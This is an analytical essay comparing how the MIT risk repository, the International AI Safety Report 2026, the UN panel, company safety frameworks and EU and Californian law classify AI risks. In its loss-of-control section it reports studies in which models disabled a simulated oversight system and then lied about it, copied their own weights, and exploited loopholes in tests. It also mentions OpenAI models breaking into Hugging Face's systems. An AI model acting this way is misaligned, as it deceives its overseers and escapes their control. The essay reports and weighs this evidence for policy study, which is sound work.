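A risk's share of entries depends on how often authors mention it and how finely they divide it. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the entries in the April 2025 version and unfair discrimination for 6%, yet nearly twice as many documents mention discrimination. Authors who write about toxic content tend to split it into many types, such as hate speech, violence and pornography, and each type adds an entry.

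The total also includes repetition. DeepMind's 2021 list and its 2022 successor are both in the database, and the coders found the same 13 subdomains in each. So the 1,725 entries represent a smaller number of different risks.

The counts also don't measure danger, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how it might interact with others. AI welfare appears in 3% of documents because few authors have written about it, and that figure is not evidence of whether AI systems can suffer. Neither classification records whether a harm has happened, so a fraud that criminals commit every day and a hypothetical AI takeover each count as one entry. Incident databases record actual events, and one from the same project covers over 1,400 incidents, according to MIT Sloan. Neither side in the dispute over speculative and present harms can therefore use the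 repository's percentages to show that its concerns are more serious.

The coding also has weaknesses. One person coded each risk, discussing difficult cases with the team, and nobody has tested whether outsiders would code the risks the same way. About one in seven entries lacked enough detail to code or did not describe a risk.

### Asking experts to rate the 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues tried to supply the missing estimates of likelihood and severity. Between September and November 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the subdomains they knew, so panels ranged from 34 to 163 people.

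For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The severity score is the average level, weighted by those points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, which scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

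The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts. These five risks had the highest scores under business as usual:

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
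| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The scores are too close for the order to mean much, but the list shows that the risks mentioned most often are not necessarily those expected to be most severe. Only 21% of the repository's documents mention competitive dynamics, while 63% mention unfair discrimination, which is not in the top five. The list also mixes present harms with speculative ones, since it includes errors that chatbots already make and abilities that people fear mainly for what they might lead to.

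The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on the scale of a global collapse of democracy, so two experts who gave the same percentage may have had different disasters in mind. The percentages also cannot be added together, because one catastrophe could involve several of the risks.

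The estimates may be too high. Some participants had nominated themselves, and all of them were rating risks in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths. Risks like misalignment, on which the experts disagreed most, have no historical rate against which to check either group's estimates.

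The ranking also changed when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th by severity score. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them.

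## The International AI Safety Report 2026

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 agreed to support an international scientific report assessing the evidence behind AI risks. The UK, which hosted the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. According to the UK government (2025), the UK will also provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for it. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second on 3 February 2026.

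### Who wrote it, and what inclusion means

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, had co-written the 2020 analysis of "near-term" and "long-term" labels. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback. AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and civil society groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, also reviewed the text. The writers decided which comments to accept. They recommended no specific policies.

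The report is a scientific review, not an agreement between governments. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the 2025 panel, but it is the only country from that panel missing from the 2026 list.

Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk in the report does not necessarily mean that it is likely or severe, or that governments should act on it. This is easy to forget, because a risk with a dozen pages in an international report looks official. Someone who cites the report as evidence that AI will escape human control needs to cite its assessment of likelihood, because having a section on the risk does not show that it is likely. Bengio and colleagues also say that their chapter on risks is not an exhaustive survey, so the absence of a section on bias is not evidence that bias is harmless.

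### Three classes, sorted by how harm comes about

The report sorts risks into three classes by what Bengio and colleagues call "mechanisms of harm", or the different ways an AI system can end up hurting someone.

| Class | How the harm comes about | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, also called "malicious use" | Someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
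| Malfunctions | A system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | People and organisations use AI widely across society and the economy | Effects on jobs and wages; risks to human autonomy |

Medicine offers an example of each. A criminal who clones a doctor's voice to trick a patient into paying a fake bill is misusing AI. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice is malfunctioning. The systemic case is less obvious because the AI may work as intended. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of using it. Bengio and colleagues cite this study when discussing human autonomy, which they define as people's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them.

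Like other classifications by cause, this one points to different remedies for different risks. Police can pursue the fraudster and engineers can improve the chatbot, but neither can do much about clinicians losing practice, which might require a hospital to change how it trains them.

EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale risks from the most capable models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may pose a systemic risk under EU law, while the International AI Safety Report classifies the same danger as misuse.

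Bengio and colleagues state that their classes are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Manipulation, for example, falls into all three. They list it under misuse because criminals and political actors use AI to deceive people. But companion chatbots designed to keep users engaged can also foster dependence, which nobody may have intended. They return to this under human autonomy. An AI system might also manipulate its overseers, which would contribute to loss of control.

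### Where the Bletchley themes went

Only one of the summit's four themes, misuse, became a class more or less intact.

| Summit theme | Place in the 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse |
| Unpredictable advances in capability | No class; covered in the chapters on capabilities and risk management |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions, with gradual loss of control partly covered under human autonomy |
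| Integration into society | Systemic risks for work and autonomy; misuse for crime and political manipulation |

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, sudden capability jumps are no longer a category of risk. Bengio and colleagues cover them in the chapter on what AI can do, which includes four scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. The chapter on risk management lists unpredictable new abilities among the reasons why managing risk is difficult. The UK's discussion paper for the summit was organized similarly. The drawback is that an official who reads only the chapter on risks will find no section on preparing for surprises.

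The International AI Safety Report 2026 groups loss of control with ordinary unreliability, such as chatbots that invent legal precedents and coding agents that introduce bugs. In both cases, a system usually does something that its developers and users did not want. However, a more capable model may make fewer mistakes and still be harder to control. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems generally became more reliable during 2025 and invented facts less often. Over the same period, models more often recognised when they were being tested and found loopholes in the tests, which could hide dangerous abilities.

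The section on loss of control covers severe scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues say that AI systems would need three things for this to happen: abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and the opportunity to do so, such as through access to cloud computing or critical infrastructure. The tendency need not come from a malfunction, because a person could instruct a system to evade control, which would also be misuse.

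Bengio and colleagues call these scenarios "active" loss of control. In the "passive" kind, people gradually hand over decisions to AI, which the report partly covers under human autonomy. The report therefore mostly separates the two kinds, which the UK's discussion paper put under one heading.

### What changed after January 2025

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, used the same three classes but covered 13 subjects, compared with eight in the 2026 edition.

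| Class | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| | Bias | No section |
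| | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| | Global divide in AI research and development | No section |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| | Environment | No section |
| | Privacy | No section |
| | Copyright | No section |
| | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

Six subjects lost their sections, five of them systemic risks. All four kinds of misuse kept theirs, so misuse grew from under a third of the subjects to half. Openly released models, which had a section in the 2025 chapter on risks, are now covered in the chapter on risk management.

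Bengio writes in the foreword that the team narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation" to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. One reason the team gives is that scientists understand these risks least, so governments that must decide before the evidence is complete most need a careful review of them. The other is that a narrower report should complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of excluded topics, but does not mention market concentration or the global divide in AI research.

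Bengio and colleagues say that some "emerging" risks have already caused documented harm, so the term does not mean speculative here. That makes it harder to see why the 2026 edition kept some present harms and dropped others. In January 2025, Bengio listed scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations among the harms already well established. The 2026 edition still has sections on scams, sexual images and unreliability, but none on bias or privacy.

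Frontier AI capabilities don't fully explain the difference. Many tools for making fake sexual images are free or cheap and require no technical skill, so this harm hardly depends on the most advanced systems. The 2025 edition reported that researchers were finding subtler forms of bias, and that AI in healthcare and workplace monitoring was creating new privacy risks, so bias and privacy risks could both have qualified as emerging. Leaving them to others was a reasonable way to divide the work, given the report's limited space, but critics of AI safety could fairly object that present injustices had again been left to someone else.

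The section on reliability includes examples of privacy and bias problems, though neither subject appears in the table of contents. It lists an AI agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool, and chatbots that gave biased medical information.

### How the report separates evidence from uncertainty

Each section on a risk gives the main findings, the changes since the previous edition and the gaps in the evidence, so readers can see how well the evidence supports each part of a claim.

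The strongest evidence on manipulation comes from experiments. In one, people who discussed trivia questions with an AI system changed their beliefs about the correct answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for those who talked to another person. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI can be at least as persuasive as non-experts in such settings. They are much less sure about its effects elsewhere, where the cost of reaching an audience and the difficulty of changing minds may limit them. Voters, unlike participants in an experiment, have not agreed to read or listen and can scroll past.

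There is also laboratory evidence for loss of control, but the behaviour observed is further from the feared outcome. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). But models could not reliably complete other steps needed to spread on their own, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power, and agents lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues therefore concluded that current systems could not cause loss of control. They found too little evidence to say whether today's abilities would develop into ones that could, and reported that experts' views range from dismissing the danger to considering human extinction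 plausible.

The 2026 edition reviewed evidence published before December 2025, and its reassuring finding about long tasks is probably now the most outdated. In July 2026 the UN panel cited research showing that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

Researchers can use employment records to study AI's effect on jobs. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but several other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with tasks that AI could technically do or assist with. Researchers often measure exposure because they lack data on who actually uses AI, and without that data it is harder to establish that AI caused a decline. Long-term forecasts are more uncertain. Economists disagree about them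 partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

### The UN panel's wider scope

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio chairs it jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, and the first full report will follow in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. The panel organises its findings mainly by area of life and covers benefits as well as risks.

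| Domain | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Recent progress, testing, possible future systems |
| Societal applications | Benefits in science, health, education and agriculture, and what they depend on |
| Economic implications | Productivity, jobs, concentration of wealth |
| Security, systems and environment | Cyberattacks, loss of control, energy and water use |
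| Human rights, information and democracy | Privacy, discrimination, surveillance, persuasion |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Neglected languages, AI companions, sexualised images of children |
| Management, governance and reliability | Human oversight, testing, whether rules work |

This arrangement can show a benefit and a harm together. The panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye who practised mathematics with AI. During practice, those using an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and those using a tutor that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the hints had reduced this negative effect. An education ministry choosing a product needs both results. The International AI Safety Report could discuss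 the lost learning under human autonomy, but its three classes don't cover the gains.

The panel's categories also draw attention to who suffers from a failure. The panel reports that translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Classified by mechanism, this is a reliability problem, but the panel discusses it under culture, alongside evidence that AI works well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. This evidence suggests that Tigrinya speakers face such errors far more often than English speakers do.

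The panel also makes child safety easier to find. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. The International AI Safety Report also covers AI-generated abuse of children, but in its section on criminal content.

Sorting risks by area of life makes a single risk harder to follow. Bias appears under security, as a failure of AI to follow human values, and also under human rights and culture. Loss of control is in the same domain as water consumption, though the two problems have almost nothing in common.

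The panel is also sometimes less careful than Bengio and colleagues in interpreting evidence. It cites a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, compared with near-zero effects in Denmark, as evidence that institutions shape how AI affects jobs. That may well be true, but the US figure is for a small group of young workers, and Bengio and colleagues cite a national study that found no overall effect in the United States either. Part of the apparent difference between the countries may therefore come from comparing different groups.

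The United Nations panel's report includes most of the subjects that the International AI Safety Report dropped, among them bias, privacy, environmental harm, market concentration and the global divide in AI development. It mentions copyright only in passing. Neither report has a section on military AI, which had received little attention at Bletchley Park, and the General Assembly's resolution explicitly excludes the subject from the panel's work.

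Agreement between the two reports should not count as fully independent confirmation. Bengio and at least two senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel, which repeatedly cites the 2026 edition.

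## Company safety frameworks and laws

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's findings do not require anyone to act. AI companies have published policies, usually called safety frameworks, that attach duties to a much shorter list of risks, and legislators in Europe and California have built on these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and that six others, including the French company Mistral AI, had promised to but had not.

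### How a threshold creates a duty

Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company or law requires stronger safeguards. The company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and commits to certain protections if a model has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic technical background in the subject as a novice. Its testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, and they cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits to protecting it against theft during development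 and to adding safeguards against misuse before releasing it. These safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for users who get around the refusals.

A model is Critical if it could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, or if it could make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

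Ziosi and colleagues explain that under safety standards for ordinary products, manufacturers begin by stating the product's intended use. A general-purpose model has too many uses to list, so testing its abilities is a practical alternative.

OpenAI first applied its Critical level on 7 August 2026, when it decided that Astra, a model in development, might have reached that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in some training of the company's latest models and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company's stated reasons were the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

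OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It had planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

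The Astra case is good evidence that a threshold can delay a commercially valuable product. It also shows how much depends on the company's own judgement, since OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Its framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, yet the company resumed smaller-scale training under stricter controls before it had confirmed Astra's rating. This may have been consistent with the framework, as OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt had not yet begun or that the new controls satisfied it, but outsiders have no easy way to check. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but in August 2026, when Astra may have reached that level, it was still promising a revision.

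### Three companies' lists

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share several categories. These are the main abilities for which each company sets thresholds:

| Framework | Harm that people cause with AI | Risks from autonomous AI or faster AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that accelerates AI research, including its own improvement |
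| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in AI and other key fields |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | AI that accelerates AI research; AI that is stealthy and aware of its situation |

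This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges drawing on a Meta framework for its criteria and adopting a type of report similar to one of Anthropic's.

All three companies also include faster AI research, which is not itself a harm. OpenAI worries that rapid progress could produce new risks before people can detect and manage them. The Bletchley Park summit had included capability jumps for much the same reason.

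The similar categories come with different commitments. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help create novel biological weapons, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong case that the AI would not make even well-funded attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers.

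Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. Its account of the incentives is reasonable, but every company can make the same argument.

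OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the rival. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers whether similar models with few protections are already public when deciding whether to accept a risk of misuse. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry.

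The latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds "tracked" levels for significant risks that appear before a model reaches the company's main thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes this change but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

### Why gradual harms drop out

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five published criteria. Because of these criteria, its list of tracked risks includes biological weapons but not discrimination. The last column below shows how the criteria apply to hiring software that disadvantages women.

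| Criterion | Question | Biased hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Is there a causal path from the ability to severe harm? | There is a clear path to unfair rejections, but not to mass casualties |
| Measurable | Can tests closely track the potential for that harm? | Yes, for example by comparing similar applications from men and women |
| Severe | Could it kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage? | Probably not |
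| Net new | Was this outcome impossible with the tools of 2021, at this scale or cost, or for this kind of person? | Mostly not, since people and older software also discriminate |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Would people feel the harm at once, or be unable to remedy it? | Usually not, since an employer can replace the software |

The hiring software easily meets the measurability criterion and fails mainly on severity, novelty and speed. Job losses might do better on severity, because they could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They would still tend to fail on speed if they came gradually and governments could respond with retraining or benefits, because a slow harm can qualify only if no feasible remedy exists.

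The last criterion makes sense because checking a model before release matters most when nobody can undo the damage afterwards. If a chatbot gives poor career advice, its developer can notice and correct it, whereas an engineered virus cannot be recalled. But correction requires someone to look for the problem and have the power to fix it, and a woman the software rejects may never learn why. The severity limit also makes it easy to overlook many modest harms, since the company is looking for one enormous outcome.

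The criteria also exclude some potentially catastrophic risks. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a "research category", which it studies without setting the same thresholds, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It puts AI that copies itself and resists shutdown in the same category because it has not yet worked out well enough how such a model would cause severe harm.

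### Manipulation leaves one framework and joins another

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The new threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to AiNews' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains*.

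OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, but it did not specify which criteria persuasion failed to meet. The company said it would instead restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate covert influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

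Google DeepMind and OpenAI could agree about how persuasive AI is and still treat manipulation differently. Google DeepMind includes it because misusing AI to manipulate people could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. OpenAI also requires a risk to be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A campaign that slowly changes public opinion might meet neither condition.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with European and Californian law. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out three levels of risk for each of the others but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a model after release is often better than testing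 it beforehand.

This argument is partly right. An influence operation may consist of thousands of messages that look harmless individually, and its effect depends on how many people see them. A test before release cannot measure that reach, but it can measure how much conversations with a model change people's beliefs, as in the trivia experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe. A company could use such tests to judge when it needs to monitor more closely, even if they could not predict an election result.

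### What European and Californian law count

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain standards. Every signatory must assess four systemic risks specified in the Code and must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

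California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct by the model.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
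|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Specified risk | Included if the model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Specified risk | Included if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Specified risk | Included if the model evades its developer or user, or does without oversight what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a person |
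| Harmful manipulation | Specified risk | Not listed |
| Numerical limit on harm | No single figure | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |

California's thresholds are far lower than the companies' own. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would exceed California's threshold but fall short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic generally reserves "catastrophic risk" for the worst possibilities, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition in a separate document.

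SB 53's thresholds apply only to harm from a single incident. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that seriously harms 60 patients in separate cases over a year. The total exceeds the threshold of 50 people, but SB 53 would not treat it as a catastrophe, because the cases were separate and bad advice is not on the law's list of conduct.

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risk" to mean harm from the wide use of AI. EU law uses the term differently, and the Code's four specified risks do not include job losses. OpenAI's document on legal compliance uses "systemic" in a third way, to cover both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks.

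Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Categories that companies chose for themselves have thus influenced the law. The law has also made OpenAI report on a category it had dropped.

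### An assessment of twelve frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, published an assessment of how much the frameworks commit companies to do. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the practice, to 100%. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked the scores for consistency.

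The overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. On identifying risks, the median was 16%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 32%.

Nine of the twelve companies monitored only two to four kinds of risk, and most did not explain their choice. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing their criteria, but note that neither explained why the excluded risks failed to meet them. Cohere did explain why it left out AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves. It considered the research methodologically immature and often without a clear account of how harm would occur, so doubts about speculative risks exist within the AI industry as well as among its critics.

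No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list, and all twelve scored 10% or less on this point. Some companies mentioned that adversarial testing might reveal new risks, but none described a search for them. This is a serious weakness because new abilities often surprise developers. The companies also published no estimates of how likely and how severe their identified risks were, which would have helped readers judge whether their priorities made sense.

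Low scores don't prove that the companies are unsafe. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a demanding standard from industries with decades of experience, and they assessed written commitments rather than what companies did. A company could have good practices that it doesn't publish, or score well for having a threshold even if it is set too high. It could also break its commitments. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, despite a commitment to share test results.

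The ranking of companies deserves less weight than the gaps they share. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, and Anthropic's score is for a policy it replaced in February 2026. Google DeepMind scored well ahead of Meta in another assessment, AI Lab Watch, and slightly behind it in this one, because the two assessments measured different things. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many of the gaps therefore exist because companies have not adopted commitments that a competitor has already made.

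Vague wording matters more now that the frameworks have legal force. If a company writes that it "may consider" pausing development, it breaks no promise by continuing. Fining companies for violating their own frameworks could encourage them to promise less, unless regulators also set minimum standards for what the frameworks contain.

### A Chinese-led alternative

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. The paper starts from the effects of AI rather than from a few dangerous abilities. Its leaders include Yi Zeng, who chaired the roundtable on capability jumps at Bletchley Park, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed, as did two of the SaferAI researchers.

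The World Internet Conference's scheme has five areas. The conference says three have already caused considerable real-world harm: misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and risks to critical systems. The effects of the fourth, "social cognition and structural risks", are gradually building up in employment and education. The fifth, catastrophic and existential risks, includes loss of control, deception and AI systems that copy themselves. The conference says the conditions that could trigger these disasters are poorly understood. Like the UN panel, it leaves out military AI.

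They also match responses to how quickly a harm develops and whether people can reverse it. They recommend prompt containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, long-term monitoring and early adjustment for slow ones, and capability thresholds and tests before deployment for consequences that may be widespread and hard to reverse. The scheme therefore covers gradual harms, which tests before release cannot always prevent. These recommendations are difficult to carry out, however. The organisation examined the readiness of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such reports, governments will struggle to respond promptly to the harms that the scheme describes as most pressing.

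### Do other laws cover present harms?

Critics can fairly object that company frameworks and the laws based on them protect most strongly against disasters that have not happened. A threshold for biological weapons does little to help someone defamed by a chatbot or rejected by hiring software because of her sex.

The companies reply that the frameworks were never meant to cover everything. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many less severe harms, Anthropic points to its usage policy and research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind cites Google's other practices for responsible AI. These programmes may be useful, but the companies do not tie them to the same published thresholds and conditions for release.

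A better reply is that existing rules on discrimination and data protection apply whether or not an employer uses AI, and the EU's AI Act adds separate duties for "high-risk" uses, including hiring. These duties fall on the companies that supply and use the hiring system, which makes sense because they know what it is for and can examine its decisions, while the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot. On this view, the EU addresses dangerous abilities through rules on models and discrimination through rules on how they are used, and neither effort distracts from the other.

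The timing of the EU's rules weakens this reply. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The duties for hiring software had been due to apply on the same day. Less than a week earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

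For 16 months, the EU can penalise a developer that neglects the risk of AI-assisted weapons, while the AI Act's main safeguards against biased hiring software are not yet in force. A rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination law, but she first has to suspect the software. The postponed duties include checking data for bias and keeping records, which would help her prove a case.

The Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late, and the same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people, from December 2026. The delay therefore doesn't show that European legislators care only about speculative risks. Still, the EU's rules on hiring won't protect applicants until December 2027, which weakens any defense of a narrow framework for frontier AI that relies on those rules.

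## Misuse: biological weapons and cyberattacks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and European and Californian law cover both forms of misuse. The evidence for them is very different. Criminals and state-linked hackers have used AI in cyberattacks on real victims, but nobody has recorded a biological attack in which AI helped the attacker, so researchers have mostly had to study the biological risk through experiments.

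### How researchers measure uplift in biology

The most informative experiments measure uplift directly by randomly assigning volunteers to two groups, setting both the same tasks and letting only one group use AI. The other group can usually search the internet, so the comparison shows what AI adds to tools people already have. If 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% without it, the uplift is twofold. When few people succeed, luck can change this ratio a lot, so researchers also give a range of values that fit the results.

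Early trials used written tasks. In one that OpenAI published in January 2024, students and biologists with doctorates answered questions, and access to GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that most public trials before theirs tested only planning or searching for information. The few laboratory trials were short or had at most ten participants.

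AI models' scores on biology tests were rising. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). It was still unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into a working experiment.

### Large uplift at a computer, little in a laboratory

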